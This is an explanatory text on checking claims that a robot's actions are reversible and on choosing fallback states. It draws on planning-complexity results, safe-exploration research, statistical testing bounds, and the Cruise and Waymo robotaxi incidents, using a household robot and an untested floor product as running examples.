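A designer who doesn't know the probability of harm can often compare options using a rough range. Let p be the probability that the product damages the floor, and keep the other figures from the example. Using the product now is worth 10 − 80p, a conclusive test followed by a decision is worth 9 − 10p, and never using the product is worth 0. Testing is the best choice for any p between about 1.4% and 90%. Experts who disagree about whether the risk is 3% or 40% can therefore agree that the manufacturer should test the product before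 any robot uses it.

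## Checking a claim that a state is recoverable or an action reversible

A test of the floor product is useful only if its result can settle whether a robot may use the product. Anyone can check that a robot hit nothing today by reading its log. It is harder to check that the robot can undo a mopping, or could have returned from wherever it went, because these claims are about events that could happen but mostly never do. Checking them involves several obstacles, and removing one leaves the others in place.

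### What one run can show

In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) work out when a finite observation settles a claim about an endless run. It does so if every possible continuation would give the same answer. For example, seeing a robot enter the failure set refutes the claim that it never does, because nothing later can undo the entry. Watching it for a finite time without seeing a failure doesn't confirm the claim. Similarly, seeing the robot reach its charging dock confirms that it eventually gets there, but failing to see this in a finite time doesn't refute the claim.

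In branching-time logic, a notation for statements about alternative futures, "the robot can always get back to the dock" is written AG EF dock. A means "in every possible future", G "at every moment", E "in some possible future" and F "at some moment". The formula means that, whatever has happened so far, at least one continuation still leads to the dock. If that continuation avoids the failure set and the robot can stay safely at the dock indefinitely, the robot's present state is recoverable.

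If the robot tidies all day and ends at the dock, that one run does not establish that it can always return there. The run shows that the robot could return from the states it passed through, but it doesn't show whether the robot could return from states it never entered, such as being inside a pantry whose door locks from the outside. If the robot instead spends the whole day in the living room, that does not refute the claim, because it may have had no reason to go back.

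*Proving Possibility Properties* (Lamport, 1998) uses a system of two numbers, x and y, that both start at 0. At each step, x goes up or down by 1 or, if x is 0, y may go up or down by 1 instead. The claim that y can always reach 17 is true, because the system can bring x back to 0 and then move y to 17. The claim holds even though y stays at 0 in a run where x climbs forever. If x instead jammed permanently on reaching 1,000, the claim would be false, but every run in which x stays below 1,000 would look the same as before.

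Linear-time logic, which describes one run at a time, has no formula for "always possible". Lamport therefore defines it relative to a specification Π, a mathematical description of the runs the system allows. "P is always possible" then means that for every finite beginning ρ of an allowed run there is a continuation τ such that

ρ followed by τ satisfies Π, and P holds at some point in τ.

Because Π is part of the definition, a proof is about the model, not the machine. Lamport considers such proofs useful mainly for checking that the model makes sense.

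In a note on *Proving Possibility Properties*, Lamport also argues that possibility is too weak a requirement for a real system. Someone without a bank account could get money out of a cash machine if a meteorite hit it, but customers need the machine to pay out whenever they press the right buttons. Similarly, a draught could blow a blanket off a heater, but no designer should rely on that.

Several runs of a system can reveal violations that a single run cannot. *If At First You Don't Succeed* (Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb, 2023) gives the example of a server that breaks a rule if it can both receive a query and close the connection from the same state. A single run shows only one of these actions, but two runs can prove the violation because both begin in the same state. If the actions follow a step whose result can vary, the runs may have reached different states, so they don't prove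 the violation.

To compare two ways a robot could clean up a spill, someone must first make the same spill twice. Even if ten methods fail, that does not prove the spill is permanent, since an eleventh might work.

### How hard the calculation is

The calculation is quick when the model lists every state. The computer works backwards from the dock, as it did from the failure set for the cart, and finds every state with a path back to the dock. But planning models usually describe a state by the values of variables, and thirty yes-or-no variables already give about a billion states.

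*On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) shows that deciding whether an action is reversible is at least as hard as planning in general. Even when undo plans must be fairly short, the problem is still harder than finding a short plan. A reversible action needs a way back from every state in which the robot might take it, whereas ordinary planning needs only one plan from one starting state.

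Med and colleagues settled most of the questions about actions with several possible results. *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, by Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, studies general rules such as "load any package into any truck". The table orders the problems roughly by difficulty. "Complete" means a problem is among the hardest in its class.

| What the computer has to decide | Difficulty | What the result assumes |
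|---|---|---|
| Some plan undoes the action | PSPACE-complete | Every action has one definite result |
| Some chance of return after each result (weak) | PSPACE-complete | The agent sees the whole state |
| Guaranteed return (strong) | EXPTIME-complete | As above, plus fairness |
| Guaranteed return with one policy for all starting states | Between EXPTIME and NEXPTIME | As above, plus fairness |
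| A general rule is reversible for a fixed list of objects | EXPSPACE-complete | Every action has one definite result |
| A general rule is reversible for any objects and any logical condition on the starting state | Undecidable | Every action has one definite result |

No known method solves PSPACE-complete problems in polynomial time. EXPTIME-complete problems provably need exponential time in the worst case, and no program can solve an undecidable problem correctly on every input.

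These results cover the worst case, and many practical questions are easier. Morak and colleagues proved that checking a rule for a single set of objects is enough to show that one fixed sequence of steps undoes it from every state. For example, a designer who shows in the model that "take the lid off" always undoes "put the lid on" for one pot has shown it for all pots.

A quick test can also rule out some actions as reversible. Suppose the robot sets a thermostat to 20 °C, whatever it was before. Houses that were set to 18 °C and 22 °C now have the same setting, so no single policy based only on the present state can restore both. Canonaco and colleagues use this test before searching. The test applies whenever an action changes a variable that its preconditions leave open, which was true of 693 of their 1,871 benchmark actions. A robot that records the old setting avoids the problem, because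 the record becomes part of the state.

### A way back that the robot cannot identify

All the results in the table assume that the model is correct. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) considers an agent that does not know which of several possible worlds it is in and may be recalled at a random moment. An exploration policy is "δ-safe" if there is a return policy that brings the agent home after the recall with probability at least δ, averaged over the possible worlds.

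The same return policy has to work in every world the agent might be in. In one example, two worlds are equally likely and each has a different way back. A return route certainly exists, but the agent cannot tell which route is the right one. If a wrong choice is final, the agent gets home only half the time. Checking AG EF separately in each world would miss this problem, because the claim is true in both.

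Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method always answers in polynomial time. Their proof can be pictured as an agent walking home through a row of rooms with three doors each. Hidden yes-or-no variables determine which doors open, and the same variable can unlock a door in one room and lock one in another. Deciding whether any setting of the variables leaves a way home is equivalent to solving 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. The difficulty depends on these links between distant places. Safe exploration usually needs such links too, because they let an agent learn about a place before going there.

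A practical method replaces the δ-safety condition with a stricter one that a computer can check efficiently. It uses the average of the possible worlds and subtracts a penalty for each uncertain step. Every policy that passes is δ-safe, but some δ-safe policies do not pass. The method was tested on a simulated Mars rover that could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only 5 degrees. With δ at 0.98, the rover gained more than twice as much information about the terrain as one without a safety condition, which soon got stuck in a crater. Using the average world without the penalty worked no better than having no safety condition.

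Moldovan and Abbeel also argue that safety is a property of policies, not of single states or actions, because risk accumulates when an action is repeated. If a drawer has a 1% chance of jamming permanently each time it is opened, a robot that opens it once has a 99% chance of still being able to put everything back. After three openings the chance is about 97%, which is below a required minimum of 98%. If opening the drawer is labelled "reversible", the label should therefore include a limit on how often the robot may do it.

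### Trials that cause the harm they test for

To test whether wood recovers from the floor product, testers have to put the product on wood, and the test ruins the wood if it does not recover. They can use a spare board, but a new board has no worn varnish or gaps where liquid collects, so its recovery is only partial evidence about a floor with twenty years of wear. They also cannot try two remedies on the same damage, because the first attempt changes it.

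Testing in a simulator avoids real damage but misses every effect that nobody modelled. If the simulator leaves out the floor's chemistry, the simulated floor recovers after every rinse, and a million runs are no better evidence than one that a real floor would recover. A learned world model can be worse, since it may also predict a way out of a state when none exists. Ma and colleagues point out that better calibration, which makes the probabilities of a model's outcomes more accurate, cannot add a hazard missing from the model.

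### When a restored state only looks the same

Suppose the robot drops a glass oven dish, picks it up and puts it back on the shelf. The dish now has a hairline crack and will break the next time it gets hot, but camera images from before and after the fall match, so any check based on images will pass. The earlier tests on databases had the same weakness, because deleting a table made the database look as it had before, even when the deletion also removed a row a colleague had added.

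Current images can also fail to show whether escape is still possible. Ma and colleagues describe two driving situations that look similar and lead to similar movements over the next few moments, but in one of them a guardrail and a car alongside leave no room to swerve.

A partial remedy is to test what an object does as well as how it looks. If the robot has knocked a smoke alarm off the ceiling and put it back, pressing the test button tells us more about whether the alarm still works than a photograph does. But on some models the button tests the siren and the battery, not the smoke sensor. A tester can check only the functions somebody has thought of. The planning results above avoid this problem only by assuming that the agent sees the whole state.

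### Three hundred trials without harm

Suppose testers mop 300 floors with the new product and see no damage. Let p be the probability that a mopping does damage. If all damage showed at once, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent trials would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994

The testers could then be 95% confident that the probability of damage is below about 1%.

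Now suppose that they watch each floor for only one day, and that the latency follows an exponential distribution with a median of 30 days. Half of the damage that is still hidden then appears in each 30-day period. The share that appears within t days is 1 − 2^(−t/30), which for one day is 0.0228, or 2.3%. A trial reveals damage only if the mopping does damage and the damage appears in time, which has a probability of 0.0228p. The trials limit this product, and not p itself:

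0.0228p ≤ 0.00994, so p ≤ 0.44

The same 300 trials are therefore compatible with a product that ruins more than 40% of floors. Watching for longer lowers the bound quickly.

| Each floor watched for | Share of damage that has appeared | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2.3% | 44% |
| 7 days | 15% | 6.7% |
| 30 days | 50% | 2.0% |
| 90 days | 87.5% | 1.1% |

Testing more floors lowers the bound less effectively than watching each floor for longer. With one day of watching per floor, the testers would need about 13,100 floors to bring the bound down to 1%.

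These figures depend on knowing the latency. If the median latency is longer than about 69 days, less than 1% of the damage appears on the first day. All 300 trials would then look clean at least 5% of the time even if every mopping ruined its floor, so the upper bound on the rate of damage is 100%. Nobody knows the median for the new product, and it could well be two years, so the trials give no useful bound.

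The exponential distribution is also an optimistic assumption, because it implies that some damage appears at once. If the product takes a week to soak through the varnish, no number of one-day trials will reveal the damage. The calculation also requires independent trials, and mopping the same floor 300 times is closer to one trial than to 300 independent ones.

The trials do support the narrower claim that the probability of damage appearing within one day is below about 1%. This holds however long damage takes to appear, and stating the one-day limit keeps readers from mistaking it for a claim about damage in general.

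### Claims with a deadline and a budget

Lamport's cash machine suggests a way to make recovery claims easier to check, which is to specify the procedure, the condition it will restore and the deadline. "The robot can undo this" specifies none of these. A single run can visibly disprove the claim "If the robot carries out this procedure, it will restore this condition by this time." The table restates "the robot can undo a mopping" in this testable form.

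| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Starting states | A varnished oak floor, at most ten minutes after mopping |
| Procedure | The robot mops twice with clean water |
| Time and cost | 15 minutes and four litres of water |
| Equivalence | A swab of the surface picks up no measurable residue |
| Model | The varnish has no cracks, so the product stays on top of it |

The deadline matters because, without one, a robot that has not finished might still succeed later, so no observation could refute the claim. Moldovan and Abbeel mention a stricter version of their condition that requires a return within a fixed number of steps. The named procedure matters for a similar reason. A skilled driver may be able to recover from a state that the car's controller cannot, so Ma and colleagues recommend judging recovery relative to a specified backup controller.

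A budget also makes it easier to reject false claims. Canonaco and colleagues calculate a lower bound on what recovery requires. If this bound exceeds the budget, no recovery within the budget exists, and the computer need not search for one. For example, a robot 40 m from the heater that drives at 0.5 m/s needs at least 80 seconds to reach it, so it cannot remove the blanket within a minute by any route. If the bound is within the budget, recovery may still be impossible, for example because something is blocking the hallway.

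Even if the rinsing claim passes its test and no residue remains, the floor may already have damage that the swab cannot detect, and the varnish in a particular home may be cracked. The designer can address the varnish by requiring someone to inspect it before the robot mops. The question of undetected damage remains open until someone finds out what the product does to the wood.

### Recovery drills

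In a recovery drill, testers put the robot into a difficult situation and have it carry out the recovery procedure. Moldovan and Abbeel's definition suggests a simple version, in which testers recall the robot at random moments and count how often it gets home in time. The moments need to be random because testers who choose them will tend to avoid awkward ones, such as when the robot is holding a pan of hot oil.

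The calculation for 300 trials works well here, since the deadline limits how long a failure to return can go unnoticed. If the robot succeeds in all of 300 independent recalls, the testers can be 95% confident that it fails in less than about 1% of recalls under similar conditions. But random recalls seldom occur in rare states. If the robot works 70 hours a week and spends one minute of them in a particular dangerous state, 300 recalls have only a 7% chance of including that state. Testers therefore have to set up such states on purpose, which they can do only for states they have thought of.

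Some states are too dangerous to reproduce in a test. To test whether a robot can remove a blanket from a heater, testers might use a cold heater and a timer that shows when the fire would have started. This tests whether the robot notices the blanket, gets there in time and can lift it, but not whether it can grip a blanket that has begun to melt.

Software agents need drills too, because a safeguard that is present may not work. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists "rollback hooks", points at which a system can undo what an agent has done, among an agent's safeguards. A useful drill triggers a hook after other people have changed the same files, because simple undo commands went wrong under those conditions in the earlier tests.

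A drill is also evidence only about the robot and the home as they were that day. After a software update or a change of furniture, the result may no longer apply, so the manufacturer has to repeat the drills it relies on.

### Staged exposure

Staged exposure means starting where mistakes are easy to recover from, and moving on only after things have gone well. Moldovan and Abbeel describe how a novice learns to fly a radio-controlled helicopter. The pilot spins up the blades until the helicopter barely lifts off, puts it down again and repeats this a few times. While practising the other controls, the pilot stays low enough that shutting the helicopter down would let it land safely. At every stage, the pilot has a recovery method that they already know will work.

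For the floor product, the stages might be a spare board, then the floor under a cupboard, then one room, then a few homes. The stages limit how much damage the product can do, but they don't make that damage reversible, because the manufacturer has no proven recovery method.

The helicopter pilot learns the result of each attempt within seconds. When damage appears slowly, each stage has to last long enough for most of it to appear. If the median latency is 30 days and the distribution is exponential, 90% of the damage appears within about 100 days. If the latency is unknown, the manufacturer has to choose the length of each stage without knowing whether it is long enough.

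The number of floors at risk then depends on the pace of the rollout. Suppose a manufacturer begins with one home, and damage always takes 24 months to show. If the number of homes doubles every three months, 256 homes are using the product when damage shows in the first one. If it doubles every month, nearly 17 million are.

Success at one stage also does not prove that the next is safe. A drone that hovers steadily at knee height may still lose control in strong wind above the rooftops, and the boards beside a sink may be wet even if the floor under a cupboard is dry.

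### Monitoring after deployment

Once robots are using the product in people's homes, monitoring can gradually extend the period a claim covers. If 300 independently chosen floors show no damage after two years, the probability of damage within two years is below about 1%, but this result gives no such bound for the third year. Only floors monitored for the whole period count in full, so a manufacturer should not add to the total a thousand floors monitored only since last month.

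For this to work, the manufacturer has to know what happened to each floor. The robots need to record when they used the product, how much they used and on which kind of wood, because few owners will remember two years later. Somebody also has to inspect the floors, because a manufacturer that relies on complaints will count a damaged floor as a success if the owner hasn't noticed the damage.

Wooden floors also wear out without any robot, so the manufacturer needs to compare them with similar floors that the robots clean with the old product, ideally in homes it has chosen at random. If a tenth of the floors in both groups look dull after two years, the new product probably isn't the cause. It probably is if 10% look dull with the new product and only 2% with the old one. Without the comparison, the manufacturer could mistake ordinary wear for damage from the product, or dismiss real damage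 as wear.

The first damaged floors also provide information about latency, which the 300 one-day trials did not. But these early cases are a biased sample, because the fastest damage appears first. If three floors show damage after five months, the typical latency could still be two years, and many of the other floors may already be impossible to save.

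## Choosing a response and a fallback state for each class

Floor inspections take two years, and in the meantime every robot has to either use the new product or leave it alone. The designer has to decide in advance how the robot responds to each class of state, including states nobody has been able to classify.

### The decision table

In this table, the failure set contains the harm itself, such as a burn, a fire, toxic gas in the kitchen or a damaged floor.

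| Class | Evidence for it | What the robot does | Whom to tell | When to review the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | A calculation or drill shows that the robot can stay out of the failure set | Continues, and keeps that way out open | Nobody; a log entry is enough | After a change to the robot, its software or the home |
| Recoverable until a deadline | A tested recovery procedure and a cautious estimate of the time left | Interrupts other tasks and starts the procedure while it can still finish | The user, if the procedure might fail | Continuously |
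| Irrecoverable | No available action avoids the failure set, even under favourable assumptions | Reduces the harm | Anyone in danger, then the manufacturer | When a new action becomes available, and after the event |
| Harmful only later | A known cause whose harm appears after the robot has moved on | Avoids the cause, or undoes it without waiting for signs of harm | Whoever can limit or repair the harm | On dates that depend on the latency |
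| Unknown | The hazard record still contains an "unknown" that matters | Uses a familiar alternative, asks or abstains | Someone who can find out | When results arrive, and on a fixed date if none do |

The designer should class a state as recoverable only if recovery is possible under cautious assumptions, and as irrecoverable only if recovery is impossible even under favourable ones. Suppose a car can't detect whether the road is wet, assumes that it is, and calculates that it can't stop in time. It might then steer into a barrier as the lesser harm, even though its brakes would have stopped it in time on a dry road. The car should attempt recovery as long as recovery is possible under some plausible assumption.

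A state can also fit two rows. A blanket on a heater, for example, is recoverable until shortly before the fire and harmful only later. The robot should follow the row that requires the earliest action, so it should remove the blanket at once rather than 28 minutes later.

When several rules apply, a program needs a fixed order for them. The decision gate that Obi and colleagues built into SafeGate stops at the first rule that applies. The first rule rejects any command with a severe hazard that nothing can prevent, such as throwing a knife at someone. The rules for deferring come after it, including one for a severe hazard that may or may not be preventable. If the user answers a question, the analysis can start again with the new information.

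### When harm can no longer be prevented

The car on the wet road cannot stop within 40 m, but full braking reduces its speed at impact from 20 m/s to about 9 m/s. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so braking cuts the energy of the collision to about a fifth. A controller that scores actions only by whether they keep the car out of the failure set would score braking no higher than any other action here, since every action leads into the set. It also needs a measure of how bad each outcome would be, such as the speed at impact.

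NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closes an investigation by the US road safety regulator, covers 2,759 reports about driverless cars from the company Cruise. Five of the reports involved a collision with a pedestrian, and three of those collisions caused injuries. In all five, the car took evasive action but could not avoid the collision.

Harm can also continue after the first failure. A model in which failure is final, like that of Thomas and colleagues, doesn't cover what a car should do after it hits someone. The designer needs a second failure set for that situation, containing states in which the injured person is harmed further.

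### Fail-safe, fail-operational and minimal risk

A fallback state is the state a system enters when it cannot continue safely. A fail-safe design responds to a fault by putting the system in a harmless state, often by cutting the power. For example, a lawnmower's blade stops when the user lets go of the handle. The IEEE 7009 standard covers fail-safe design for autonomous systems. A fail-operational design keeps the system working after a fault, perhaps with reduced abilities, because stopping would be dangerous, as it would be for an aircraft in flight.

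Robots may need to keep working briefly before they shut down. SafeGate gives each authorised task a set of conditions that trigger an immediate halt, which is sensible while a robot folds laundry. But if the robot is holding a pan of oil over a lit hob, halting with the motors on leaves the oil heating, and cutting the power may make the robot drop the pan. It has to keep working for the ten seconds or so it needs to turn off the hob and put the pan down, and can then switch itself off. The designer has to provide backup power and control for those ten seconds, but not for the whole cooking task.

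For cars, the usual fallback state is the "minimal risk condition". BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, gives two definitions. The January version describes a state in which "the likelihood of a collision is minimised", and the June version describes a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. Both cover only crash risk, so a car parked across the exit of a fire station could satisfy either.

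SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, also uses the term. At level 4, the automated system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself, while at level 3 it may need a human driver to do so. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2022) points out that this distinction can become circular. If any stop that a system can manage counts as a minimal risk condition, a system that always halts in its lane qualifies as level 4, and no system would be classed as level 3.

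The proposed solution separates the attainable condition, which is the best state this system can reach now, from the expected condition, which is the best state a fully working system could reach with the same vehicle on the same road. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, both may be a stop in the lane. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the attainable condition may be a stop in the lane, but the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder. The system has then failed, even if it chose the best available action. This distinction keeps a designer from lowering the standard to fit a system without backup sensors.

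New United Nations rules on automated driving use the term "mitigated risk condition". The proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* does not fix where the car must end up. Its examples range from a stop in the lane to the nearest parking spot. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal about reporting, notes that the draft text does not require a report when a car reaches this condition in an unsafe place. Under that text, failing to reach the condition would trigger a report, but reaching it on a level crossing might not.

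Handing control to a person may be the safest response to some changes and an unsafe response to others, according to *Defining safe system response to changes*, guidance from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York. The guidance does not yet explain how to tell them apart, since its entry for practical guidance is "To be determined". One partial test is whether the person has enough time to take over. The car 40 m from an obstacle on the dry road has to brake within three quarters of a second, which is too little time for someone reading a book to look up, understand the danger and take control.

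### A pedestrian under a Cruise car

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the driverless car braked hard and steered right but still hit her. It stopped, then tried to pull out of traffic with her underneath. IoT World Today's *Cruise Recalls, Updates Its Self-Driving Cars After Accident* reports that it moved 20 feet (about 6 m). Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* reports that the car stopped on top of her and first responders had to free her.

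Cruise had treated the roadside as the safe state after many kinds of collision. Its software chose between pulling over and staying still based on details such as the point of impact and apparent severity. It misclassified this collision as a side impact and chose to pull over. The roadside was no more dangerous than usual, but the car could not get there without dragging the pedestrian. A designer therefore has to assess the route to a fallback state as well as the state itself.

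If the car stays still unnecessarily after a minor side impact, it blocks a lane for a while, but if it moves with a person underneath, it can kill them. When the sensors cannot rule out a person under the car, staying still is the better choice, even if such accidents are very rare.

Cruise took its driverless fleet off the road on 26 October and recalled the software in 950 vehicles on 7 November. With the update, the car in this crash would have stayed still. The company had first spent about three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations to find out when the error could recur. The recalled software dated back as far as October 2021, so the fault may have existed for up to two years before the crash. California suspended the company's robotaxis, and by the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, Cruise had gone out of business.

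### Robotaxis in a blackout

Staying still would have spared the pedestrian further injury, but it caused trouble in the same city two years later. On 20 December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution during early deployment. Waymo treated waiting at the junction for an answer as the safe state.

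Remote assistance works if few cars request it at once. Suppose ten staff each answer one request per minute. With nine requests a minute, they can keep up. With fifteen, the backlog grows by five a minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting and the last one will wait another half hour. Waymo's staffing figures are not public, and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that the company declined to give city supervisors the ratio of remote operators to cars.

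In a filing to California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reports that requests rose well above normal at about 5 pm, five hours after the first signals failed. It suspended rides at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help, though some had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it.

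*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that, during the blackout, a stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and others obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. The city adds that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout itself. Waymo attributed the slow hotline to the same surge in requests, which means the backup and the main system failed for the same reason.

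Stanford CIS noted after the outage that some robotaxis were also blocking each other, so particular cars may have to be moved first. A state description that covers only one car and its surroundings misses such blocking. To classify a standstill correctly, the company also has to know how many other cars are waiting, how long the queue for help is and whether an ambulance needs the road. These factors would matter even more in an earthquake, flood or fire, when hundreds of frozen robotaxis could be in the way, as Axios warns in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

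Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. In April 2026, California adopted rules that require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July (Digital Policy Alert, *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*). The state had published its first draft of the rules in April 2025, before the blackout, so they were not simply a reaction to it.

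### The kitchen robot's four cases

The robot's class can change within seconds, so the designer has to classify moments and not whole accidents.

| Moment | Class | What the robot does | Whom it tells | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot pan starts to slide | Recoverable until a deadline | Blocks the pan with its arm | Anyone near the counter | Many times a second |
| Pan is beyond the arm's reach | Irrecoverable | Turns off the hob and keeps its arm clear | People nearby, then the manufacturer | After the accident |
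| Blanket lies on a heater | Harmful only later | Removes it at once | The owner, if it cannot | Each time it leaves a room |
| Bleach is in the basin, and the robot holds a closed bottle of ammonia | Recoverable | Puts the bottle away unopened | Nobody | Before it opens any cleaner |
| Ammonia is falling towards the bleach | Irrecoverable | Stops pouring and moves away from the exit | Everyone at home, then the manufacturer | After the accident |
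| Robot is about to mop with the untested product | Unknown | Uses the old product | The owner and the manufacturer | When test results arrive, or after six months |

For the pan, the evidence is the measured time the arm needs to block it. A pan sliding at 0.5 m/s reaches an edge 40 cm away in 0.8 seconds. If drills with a cold pan show that the arm needs 0.5 seconds, the robot has 0.3 seconds to notice the movement and react. Once the pan is falling, a warning comes too late, so most of the plan for reducing harm has to come earlier. For example, the robot can ask people to stand back before it moves hot oil. After the fall, it can still turn off the flame and warn people about the oil on the floor.

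It is common knowledge that a heater can set a blanket on fire, and the difficulty is making sure that the robot can get back. If a door has locked behind it, the robot calls the owner. A designer can also let the robot switch off the heater's socket, which gives it another way to prevent the fire from any room.

The evidence the robot needs about bleach and ammonia is on their labels. If it cannot read one, it assigns the class "unknown" and leaves the bottle closed. Once the liquids are about to mix, the robot's usual fallback of halting in place could be dangerous, because if it stops in the kitchen doorway, it blocks the family's way out, much as the stalled robotaxis blocked fire engines.

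For the floor, the robot can fall back on the old product if it has a long record on similar wood. The robot notifies the manufacturer as well as the owner, because the manufacturer can pay for a test.

### Changing a class while robots are in use

A robot can safely move a state to a stricter class by itself, for example when a new sensor reading suggests danger, but only a person with new evidence should move one to a more permissive class. Waymo's blackout marking is a permissive change because it reduces the number of checks before a car crosses a dark junction. The company therefore has to mark the right area and remove the mark when the power returns.

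Regulators now expect manufacturers to keep their safety work up to date after launch. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved rules for automated driving in June 2026 that require audited safety management over a system's full life cycle and continuous monitoring on the road. The rules are not yet in force as a UN regulation and cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, because the official notice of 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives countries six months to object. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the safety case, a manufacturer's structured argument that its vehicle is safe, as a document that manufacturers must refine throughout the system's lifecycle. Both sets of rules concern road vehicles, but updating safety work after launch would also help with the kitchen floor.

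Suppose tests on spare boards show that the new product damages oak unless it is rinsed off within 20 minutes, and that the damage appears after about two years. A freshly mopped oak floor then moves from "unknown" to "recoverable until a deadline". If rinsing takes 15 minutes, the robot has to start within five. It may therefore use the product only if it already has enough battery power and clean water for the rinse.

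If the robot misses the deadline, it can no longer prevent the damage, so the floor's state is irrecoverable even though the harm appears only later. The same applies to any oak floor that a robot mopped with the product and did not rinse before the test results arrived. The manufacturer can find those homes if the robots recorded each mopping. It should tell the owners at once, because a floor fitter may still be able to treat the boards before the damage shows.
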